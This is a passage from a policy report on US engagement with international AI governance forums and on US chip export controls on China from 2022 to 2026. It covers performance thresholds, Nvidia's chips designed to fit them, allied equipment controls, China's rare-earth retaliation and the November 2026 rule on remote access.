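The third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, went worse, with only 35 of the 85 countries present signing the declaration on the day. The declaration contained 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. Governments would share information about how they oversee such weapons, but only "where consistent with national security". Several delegates blamed the low count on tension between the United States and its European allies, which they said had made some countries wary of signing joint agreements (Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), from Reuters).

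The American refusal was consistent with what the administration had told the Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive" and claimed to set the "global gold standard" for responsible military use.

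Support for the A Coruña text has grown since. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 endorsers, including every national member of the network of AI safety institutes except the United States: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The United States launched that network without China, and neither country has endorsed the declaration.

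It is unclear whether a fourth summit will follow. South Korea's president told the Security Council in September 2025 that his country and the Netherlands had introduced the first General Assembly resolution on military AI the year before, according to a UN transcript. If the summits stop, the talks may move to the UN, from which China cannot be excluded.

### Who gains when Washington stays away

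Caroli and Mande argue that the American rejection reinforces a "leadership vacuum" that China appears ready to fill. Okolo (2026) supports this view in *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building*, pointing out that China has run workshops in Shanghai and Beijing for participants from more than 40 countries and announced a joint laboratory with Brazil for AI in agriculture. Nigeria's government has expressed support for Chinese proposals on AI governance. Over the same period, the United States closed its main aid agency, USAID, and left several digital programmes dormant or in doubt. Okolo fears that norms written without the United States will build authoritarian practices into AI systems across much of the world.

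The General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building in July 2024, when the United States was active at the UN and supported the text. The later US withdrawal may have widened a Chinese lead on that issue, but it can't have created it.

Some of Okolo's evidence also concerns price, which a more senior American delegate in Geneva would not have changed. She writes that African researchers increasingly use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek because they cost less than American ones. Participants in a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise similarly said that China has delivered capacity-building more through models that anyone can download than through diplomatic commitments.

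In the UN bodies, much of the influence has gone to smaller states. Spain and Costa Rica negotiated the resolution, El Salvador and Estonia ran the first Dialogue, and the panel's rules cap China at two members. China gained even less from the military summits, where it also declined to back the last text. But it has gained an audience among developing countries. It can tell them that it wants them included in the UN talks, while the United States votes against those talks. It has also set up its own organisation, WAICO, for countries that want more than discussion.

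Washington replies that these bodies achieve little, and a good deal of evidence supports this. Nothing the Dialogue produces binds any government. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and rights groups, helped run discussion groups in Geneva, which concluded that multilateral AI governance had created places to exchange views but had not given affected communities real agency. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the Assembly would achieve anything substantive in September without US-Chinese cooperation on specific issues.

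If the bodies are this weak, however, China gains little from leading them, and the United States has little reason to fear them. Yet the US delegate warned the Assembly in February that the UN might "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The American objection is more coherent as a concern about the future, that governments will later turn the phrases agreed in weak forums into rules.

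Washington is also partly responsible for the weakness. The same participants agreed that American engagement would improve the prospects of any multilateral forum, and Caroli and Mande wrote that meaningful global governance is difficult without the country that leads in the technology. Staying out therefore makes the claim that these forums are ineffective more accurate. Axios (2025) pointed to a risk unrelated to China: after an AI disaster, the United States might not be part of any agreement other countries reach on how to respond.

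The administration also argues that American standards spread with American chips and models, whatever the UN publishes. This may well be the better strategy, but it depends on Washington being willing to sell and other governments trusting it to keep selling.

The next test is the Dialogue's second session, in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI, which the first pair did not do. Those understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The United States can argue over the wording if it takes part, but the February 2026 vote suggests that it could not block the outcome from outside.

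## Chip export controls on China since 2022

The United States has far more power over who can buy advanced chips than it has at the United Nations. Its export controls on China had mostly targeted named organisations such as Huawei until 7 October 2022, when it issued a rule that applied to every buyer in China, including universities and internet companies with no known military ties.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified this breadth by saying that China was using advanced computers to help design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and AI tools to monitor its citizens. It also argued that, because of military-civil fusion, sellers could no longer reliably tell where an item would end up.

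### The limits of October 2022

A chip needed a licence if it reached two limits at once. The first was a score of 4,800, which BIS calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers reaches this limit exactly, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The second limit was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

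Chips must exchange data quickly because developers train a large model on thousands of them together. Each chip does part of the calculation and must keep passing results to the others, so slow links leave fast processors idle.

Officials reviewed most licence applications under a presumption of denial, but they judged case by case any applications to send chip-making equipment to plants in China owned by companies from the United States or friendly countries.

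The rule took effect before the public comment period ended. BIS did this partly to keep buyers from stockpiling, according to *Export Controls* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

### Chips designed to fit the rule

Nvidia soon found a legal way to keep selling to China. Its A100 and H100 chips were over the limits, so it made Chinese versions, the A800 and H800, that could exchange only about 400 gigabytes of data per second. Their processors were still above the performance limit, but a chip needed a licence only if it reached both the performance and data transfer limits.

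BIS concluded that chips with slower links could train AI models nearly as well as the banned ones. In October 2023 it dropped the limit on links and introduced performance density, the performance score divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS wanted to control chips with scores as low as 1,600 because Chinese companies could have bought weaker chips in larger numbers. A plain limit of 1,600 would also have caught gaming chips and discontinued models, which officials didn't want to control, so BIS used density to separate modern, efficient chips from old ones.

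Under the revised rule, a data-centre chip needs a regular licence if it scores 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92. Chips in a band just below these limits can go to China only after the seller notifies BIS, which has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. The band starts at a score of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

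Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9. Both figures were just outside the band, so Nvidia could sell it without notifying the US government. The 2023 limits also did not cover memory. The H20 was weak for training, but it could read its memory faster than the H100. This made it good at running trained models, because a chip running a model spends much of its time fetching data from memory.

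| Date | Decision | Nvidia chips affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires a licence for chips that reach both the performance and the link limit | A100 and H100 blocked; A800 and H800 designed to fit |
| October 2023 | BIS drops the link limit and adds performance density | A800 and H800 blocked; H20 designed to fit |
| April 2025 | Officials tell Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence | H20 blocked |
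| July 2025 | The administration says it will license the H20 | H20 allowed |
| January 2026 | BIS ends the presumption of denial for a class of stronger chips | H200 allowed case by case |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops its licensed shipments to China | H200 and related chips halted by the seller |

### Why the Netherlands and Japan had to agree

Limits on finished chips would achieve little if China could make equally good ones, so the 2022 rule also covered chip-making equipment. It restricted supplies to plants in China that make processors at the 14 to 16 nanometre generation or better, and to plants that make advanced memory. Smaller numbers refer to newer generations of manufacturing technology, which get more computing power from the same area of silicon.

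American firms are strong in several steps of chip-making, but ASML makes the leading lithography machines, with Japan's Nikon as a smaller competitor. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, sells machines that compete directly with American ones. If only American companies had stopped selling, Chinese factories could have bought more from Japan, and the United States would have lost sales without slowing China much.

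Washington could have tried to use the foreign direct product rule to force its allies to comply, since their chipmaking machines contain American technology. That would have given their companies a reason to remove the American parts. BIS presented its October 2022 rule as unilateral and said shared controls would replace it if a multilateral regime adopted them.

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on chip-making equipment in January 2023 but did not publish its terms. Japan required export licences for 23 types of equipment from July 2023. The Dutch government had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019 by withholding a licence, and from September 2023 it also required licences for the more advanced of ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines. In 2024 it extended the requirement to two more models. Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch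 rules named China. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security applied the foreign direct product rule to more chip-making equipment in December 2024, it exempted both countries.

Japan and the Netherlands took most of a year to adopt controls that the United States had imposed within days, and Chinese factories used the time to buy chipmaking machines. China accounted for about half of ASML's system sales in early 2024.

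Deep ultraviolet machines, though older, can also draw finer features than a single pass allows if a factory exposes the same layer of silicon several times, although this costs more and spoils more chips. In September 2023 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, a generation that Washington had hoped to keep out of China's reach.

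The Dutch ban on extreme ultraviolet machines matters more for the most advanced chips. *Balancing the Ledger*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, judged that the ban should, in principle, prevent China from making chips at the two- and three-nanometre generations. China is trying to build its own machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had a prototype that could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip.

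High-bandwidth memory was the last major component to be controlled. In December 2024 BIS set a limit on how much data memory can deliver per square millimetre, and every type then in mass production exceeded it. The control covers memory from South Korea as well as the United States. Chinese companies had expected it, and Reuters had reported months earlier that Huawei and others were stockpiling memory from Samsung.

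### Reversals on the H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. Three months later the administration reversed the decision, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The deal that gave the US government a 15% share followed in August.

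Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

The H200 was a much larger concession. Its performance score is about 15,800, more than six times the H20's and more than three times the 2022 limit. The January 2026 rule ended the presumption of denial for chips that scored below 21,000 and met a limit on memory speed. Even so, the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, and the administration never approved Blackwell, the generation in between, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

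Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the rule's conditions. Nvidia could ship to China at most half the quantity it shipped to American customers. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen their customers. The exporter had to show that the sales would not reduce US supply. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

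Between December 2025 and May 2026, the administration licensed the export of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to House committee data cited in HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. But exports were still minimal in July 2026 because Beijing also required import licences. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August, James reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

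Even after that, most of the chips did not reach the mainland. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, and several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

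The licence figures are therefore a better guide to what Washington was willing to sell than to China's computing power. They also weaken the argument that these sales keep China dependent. Beijing restricted the chips even though Chinese companies were short of computing power, which suggests that by 2026 it considered dependence on Nvidia a greater risk than a shortage.

### How many chips China makes

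Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. The estimates probably differ because Kessler was describing what Huawei could manufacture, while SemiAnalysis took into account parts that Huawei had already stockpiled.

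In October 2024 TechInsights found a processor made by Taiwan's TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend chip, although the United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC four years earlier. A Chinese design company had apparently placed the order. CSIS researchers later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million TSMC processor dies this way. Under the 2023 revision of the controls, chip factories were supposed to investigate designs with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but CSET notes that factories cannot easily measure a design's performance and mostly rely on what the customer tells them.

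Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total output of AI computing power that year was about 5% of Nvidia's. He expected the share to fall to about 2% in 2027 because Nvidia was improving its chips faster and selling more of them. His 2025 figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's Ascend line made up about 6% of AI chips.

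Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, had roughly three-quarters of the H200's performance score. Huawei compensates by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them and on paper outperforms a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, but it needs about four times the electricity. China can afford the extra electricity more easily than a country with expensive power, but linking more chips also uses up an already scarce supply.

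Software is another obstacle because most developers write their training programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving them to Huawei's chips takes time and causes faults. Business Standard, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that large Chinese technology companies still depend heavily on CUDA for training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI start-up, plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main platform for training its next model, V5, in 2027.

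### More from fewer chips

China has also responded by training models with less computing power, and DeepSeek is the usual example. In December 2024 it published V3, a model competitive with the best American ones of the time. It reported that the final training run took 2,048 H800 chips about two months and would have cost $5.6 million at rental prices. This figure left out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of the data centre.

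Three methods account for much of the saving. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek did much of the calculation with 8-bit numbers, which take less time and memory than the usual 16-bit ones. Its engineers also wrote low-level code to schedule traffic between chips, which helped compensate for the slower links that Nvidia had given the H800 to satisfy the 2022 rule.

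V3 shows that the first set of limits was loose, because Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023. Many commentators took V3 as proof that export controls had failed, but it is weaker evidence than that. Efficiency does not necessarily help China close the gap either, because DeepSeek published its methods and American companies can apply them to many more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

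### Rare earths and the trade truce

China's most effective reply was to restrict materials that the United States needs. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a move widely seen as retaliation for new American chip controls, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for motors, missiles and some chip-making machines.

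On 9 October 2025 Beijing went further and copied the American practice of applying export controls to foreign companies, which Washington had used since 2020 to control exports from factories in Taiwan. Companies anywhere in the world would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the products' value. Beijing would individually review applications connected with advanced chips.

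China's new rare-earth controls came ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by a listed one, a measure that Beijing resented. The extension stopped listed companies from buying freely through subsidiaries that BIS had not named. President Trump responded to China's controls by threatening an extra 100% tariff. At the end of October, he and President Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a truce. China suspended the October controls and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for a year, and the United States suspended its ownership rule for the same period.

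Washington thus gave up an export control, at least temporarily, in return for minerals. China could demand this because of its market position. It produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to US estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*.

However, this leverage did not prevent the November 2026 rule on remote access. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. But eight days after the rule was published, the ministry extended the pause on the minerals ban to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban on sales to the American military remains in force.

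One reason for China's restraint is that Xi wants stable relations with the United States before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Another may be that cutting off mineral supplies gives other countries more reason to open their own mines and refineries, which would weaken Beijing's leverage. American controls have similarly given China more reason to make its own chips. The truce's main terms expire on 10 January 2027.

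### How much computing power each side has

According to the UN scientific panel, the United States has about five times China's computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese companies have good reasons not to disclose what they own, and because counting by location assigns a data centre in Malaysia to Malaysia even if a Chinese company rents all of it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented capacity abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard.

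Smuggling adds more chips, though nobody knows exactly how many. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, as Mollman and Feldman report in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had not broken any export rules and blamed a supply chain that reached down to "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

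Technical evidence also suggests that Chinese developers have used chips they could not legally buy. A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported the same about recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. The patterns can suggest which chips a developer used but not where the chips were. A company that rented Blackwell chips in Singapore before the November 2026 rule may have broken no American law, while a company that had them in Shanghai would have needed smuggled chips.

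### How far Chinese models trail

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. The estimate compares models by how they are released, so the open-weight group would include an American open-weight model and exclude a Chinese company's closed one. People often quote such figures as the gap between China and the United States anyway, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

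The estimate depends on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Developers can tune a model to do well on them, so a model that matches an American competitor's score may still be less reliable at real work. Benchmarks also don't measure how many users a company can serve, which depends directly on its chip supply. The estimate excludes unreleased models too, although an American laboratory may use its strongest model internally for months.

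Britain's AI Security Institute, announced at Bletchley under an earlier name, estimated in July 2026 that Chinese models trailed by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. This measure is narrower but perhaps more relevant to governments, since breaking into computer systems is among the military uses that the controls are supposed to slow. The estimate does not cover science, language or weapons design.

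Neither figure is recent enough to establish the current position. Epoch AI published its estimate before the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, which Business Standard describes as a major step towards narrowing the gap with closed models. American companies have also released stronger models since then. An earlier Epoch AI study directly compared Chinese and American models and found that the Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023.

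These lags are shorter than one would expect from the difference in computing power. Epoch AI has found that the computing power used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. If progress depended on computing power alone, a country with a fifth as much would be roughly a year behind. This calculation is rough because a company can concentrate its chips on one model, but it suggests that Chinese developers make up part of the difference in other ways. Rented and smuggled chips, efficient methods, others' published research, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) are all plausible explanations.

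The gap between American and Chinese models is a poor test of the chip controls. If Chinese companies trained their best models on American chips, a short lag shows that chips are getting past the controls, but it is little evidence of how China would do with only its own chips.

### Did the controls slow China or speed up its self-reliance?

The case that the controls slowed China is strongest for equipment and memory. China has money, engineers and a large market, but it cannot make leading chips in quantity because it lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and enough high-bandwidth memory. McGuire estimates that Huawei's output is likely to fall further behind Nvidia's. Chinese executives also say the controls hurt. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said that the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express.

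The opposing argument is that the controls created a protected market for Chinese suppliers. Whitney (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argues that American restrictions led Chinese companies to "design out" American technology, replacing it wherever they could. Before 2022, Chinese companies had little reason to buy inferior local machines or chips, but the controls gave them a reason to do so. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in the argument, similarly warns that the restrictions encourage Huawei and others to develop alternatives to his products while American firms lose the world's second-largest economy, according to National Herald's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia return offers China a possible opening*.

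The timing of Chinese policy gives some support to both sides. Beijing's plan for a self-sufficient chip industry predates the controls, but the national chip fund it set up in 2024 was about as large as the 2014 and 2019 funds combined. The controls probably also made Chinese companies, which had often preferred foreign suppliers, more willing to go along with the plan.

The controls can both slow China's progress and help its chip companies, if the two effects work at different speeds. A company can replace an American chip design within a few years, and Huawei has partly done so. To replace ASML's chipmaking machines, China would have to reproduce a supply chain that took Western and Japanese companies decades to build. Controls on finished chips have therefore been easier to get around than controls on equipment, and have helped Chinese competitors more.

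Beijing's handling of the H20 and the H200 suggests that selling China more chips does not undo its push for self-reliance. Supporters of sales can reply that the offer came too late, after years of controls had convinced Beijing that Washington might cut off supplies at any time. The reversals of 2025 and 2026 would have strengthened that belief. The Korea Times reports that two bills in Congress to tighten the controls further, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, have support from both parties. A Chinese company that builds its plans around American chips would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

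DeepSeek's V5 should provide better evidence of the controls' effects than any current estimate. If DeepSeek trains a competitive model mainly on Huawei's chips in 2027, the claim that the controls hastened China's independence will be much harder to dismiss. If DeepSeek falls back on Nvidia's chips or its model is well behind its rivals, that will count in favour of the controls, provided that the cause is the chips and not a mistake in the model's design.

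## Chip rules for other countries

If the US required licences only for chip exports to China, Chinese companies could still open data centres in Malaysia or rent chips there from local owners, and traders in third countries could send chips on to China. The US has therefore extended its licensing to other countries, including many friendly ones.

US chip rules for other countries began with the October 2023 revision of the export controls. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, wherever the chips were going, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The revision also required licences for shipments to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where American officials saw a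 risk of diversion.

These BIS rules apply to companies from China, Macau and the other countries in Country Group D:5, which are under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 countries in the group, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Cambodia and Burma are also in it, so a Cambodian company needs the same permission as a Chinese one. But China is the only member with a large AI industry, so in practice the rules mainly affect Chinese companies.

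### The AI Diffusion Rule

Until January 2025, exporters could send advanced chips to most countries without a licence. That month, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for every shipment abroad unless it qualified for an exception. The exceptions depended mainly on the country.

Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes the rule's three groups of countries. Buyers in 18 favoured countries could import unlimited chips unless their parent company was in an embargoed country. The 18 were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and ten members of the European Union. Officials would refuse licences by default for China, Macau and the other embargoed countries. All remaining countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil,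 fell into a middle group with limited access.

Each country in the middle group had a default allocation of 790 million points for 2025 through 2027. BIS added up the performance scores of all the chips a country imported, using the same score it uses to classify individual chips. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the allocation came to roughly 50,000 H100s per country. A country could double its allocation if its government gave Washington satisfactory security commitments. The doubled allocation was roughly the number of H100s that Elon Musk's company xAI had installed in a single data centre in Memphis by late 2024.

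Two further provisions softened the limits. Any buyer in the middle group could import up to 26.9 million points a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, which was enough for a university or a mid-sized company. Large operators could also apply for a standing authorisation. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), companies from the United States and some partner countries could get one covering data centres almost anywhere in the world if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and the favoured countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. Companies from the middle group could seek authorisation only for particular countries and up to a set size.

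The Biden administration set these percentages both to stop diversion and to keep the largest AI data centres, and therefore the training of the most capable models, in the United States and a few allied countries. Under these limits, even an authorised American cloud company with no Chinese customers could not have put a tenth of its chips in Malaysia or the Emirates.

European governments objected because the rule split the EU. Seventeen of its 27 members, including Poland, Portugal and Austria, were in the middle group although they share a single market with Germany and France. On the day of the announcement, the European Commission said the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. Nvidia accused the administration of drafting more than 200 pages of regulation in secret. Oracle, which rents out computing power worldwide, warned that American companies would lose customers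 to Chinese ones.

Oracle's warning was more plausible for the late 2020s than for 2025. Chinese companies could not meet demand for AI chips in their own market in 2025, so they had few to offer Poland or India. But a government planning data centres for the next decade has to guess who will sell it chips, and after the rule, more than a hundred governments knew that Washington might ration theirs.

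The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. BIS argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners. President Trump was in the Gulf that week, where Saudi Arabia and the Emirates both wanted far more chips than a default allocation would have allowed.

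The Diffusion Rule stayed on the books for another 18 months after BIS announced that it would not enforce it, and this caused confusion. The rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad into the same section of the regulations as the new worldwide licence. When BIS said it would not enforce the worldwide licence, some exporters wondered whether it had also stopped enforcing the older requirement. According to Quartz (2026), the concern was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to buy high-end chips. BIS did not respond until 31 May 2026, when it said that the 2023 requirement had applied throughout, but that genuine data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had until further notice.

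### A warning about Huawei's chips

On the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS also tried to limit what other countries could buy from China. It issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend AI chips, which it summarised in a press release as meaning that using these chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls.

Under the foreign direct product rule, a factory that makes Huawei's chips with listed American technology needs a licence, which BIS has not granted. BIS therefore considered it likely that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D were made in violation of the rule. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, service or use an item if they know it is connected to a violation. BIS's public announcement of its suspicion made it harder for buyers in other countries to claim ignorance.

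Within days BIS removed the words "anywhere in the world" from the press release and described the guidance as an alert to industry about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips. The change softened the diplomatic message more than the legal reach, because General Prohibition 10 has no geographical limit. China's Commerce Ministry said anyone who helped carry out the American measure might be breaking Chinese law. A company in a third country could therefore offend Beijing if it stopped buying Ascend chips or Washington if it continued.

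On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said the country would be the first to deploy Huawei's Ascend-powered AI servers at national scale, with 3,000 units in operation by 2026. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, cited the announcement as a sign that Chinese AI was spreading abroad. The next day Teo's office told Bloomberg it was retracting her remarks on Huawei, but gave no reason. Malaysia's trade ministry then described the project as a private company's initiative that the government had not endorsed, and Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia.

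The American guidance, issued a week earlier, may have prompted the retraction, but Teo may also have announced something her government had never approved. If Huawei was telling the truth, there was no sale for the guidance to stop. The episode is better evidence that Malaysian officials did not want to appear to choose Huawei than that they had turned down its chips.

### Renting instead of buying

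For most of this period, American export law did not cover remote access to chips, because no chip crosses a border when a customer rents one in a data centre abroad. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity remotely was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent thousands of Nvidia Blackwell chips in Malaysia, although it could not lawfully receive them in China.

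The 2009 advice made sense when cloud customers mostly rented ordinary processors that they could also have bought. It became a problem for Washington after October 2022, when the US began restricting chips valued mainly for the calculations they could perform. For someone training a model, renting a chip for six months is nearly as good as owning it.

In May 2025 BIS warned data-centre operators that they might need a licence if they knew that a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial customers. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented capacity abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, which gives an idea of how much business remained lawful.

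Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, said that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the previous two years had passed through Southeast Asia. Chinese demand for remote access to computing power also helped finance the region's data-centre boom. Malaysia attracted $4 billion of data-centre investment in the first three quarters of 2025 and Thailand $9 billion, which put both among the world's top recipients.

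The issue became urgent because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Press reports accused Megaspeed of helping to get Nvidia chips into China in breach of the export controls. The company denies diverting any chips and says it conducted "legitimate and lawful business". From late October 2026, reports also alleged ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia later reinstated him.

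The allegation matters legally because it is about chips that moved. The rules would have allowed Megaspeed to rent out chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers. The purchases also show how little was left of the Diffusion Rule's limits. Roughly assuming that each chip and its share of a server cost $50,000, $4.8 billion would buy about 96,000 chips, nearly twice as many H100s as the rule would have allocated by default to all of Malaysia for three years.

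Political pressure was high by then. The New York Post reported criticism of Commerce officials for failing to act on Megaspeed. Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese AI companies were hurrying to reserve capacity abroad before new restrictions arrived. Nvidia lobbied against a rule on remote access, arguing that it would backfire on the United States.

### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department released the rule four days after Huang's resignation. The announcement describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Because BIS normally writes its own rules, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this wording as a sign that the government had been divided over whether to issue this one.

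BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduces two separate licence requirements, one based on where the chips are going and the other on whom the data centre serves.

The destination requirement applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Information reported before the release that Norway and South Africa would also be listed, but the published rule includes neither. The rule also restores the older licence requirements that the Diffusion Rule had absorbed, which cover the Gulf states and other countries. Holland & Knight notes an exception for the Emirates when a transaction involves only entities approved in advance.

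Chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need a licence, but the shipments require monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Microsoft can therefore keep sending chips to a data centre in Malaysia while a Malaysian telecoms company waits for permission. BIS justifies the difference by the risk of diversion, and American officials can more easily investigate an American company. The exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over local ones, which fits the administration's aim of having other countries use American infrastructure.

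The requirement on customers applies everywhere, including in countries that need no licence to import chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives a company from China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million points of computing power. TechCrunch calculated that this is about 750 H100s. BIS will judge applications case by case. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together if they share computing resources or workloads, and that access through an intermediary counts the same as direct access.

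The duty also applies to data centres that already own their chips. An operator must get American permission before it begins to serve a Chinese company above the limit, even if it bought the chips legally and has no presence in the United States. Operators that were already doing so when BIS published the rule on 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Chinese companies that rushed to reserve capacity before the rule therefore gained about three months.

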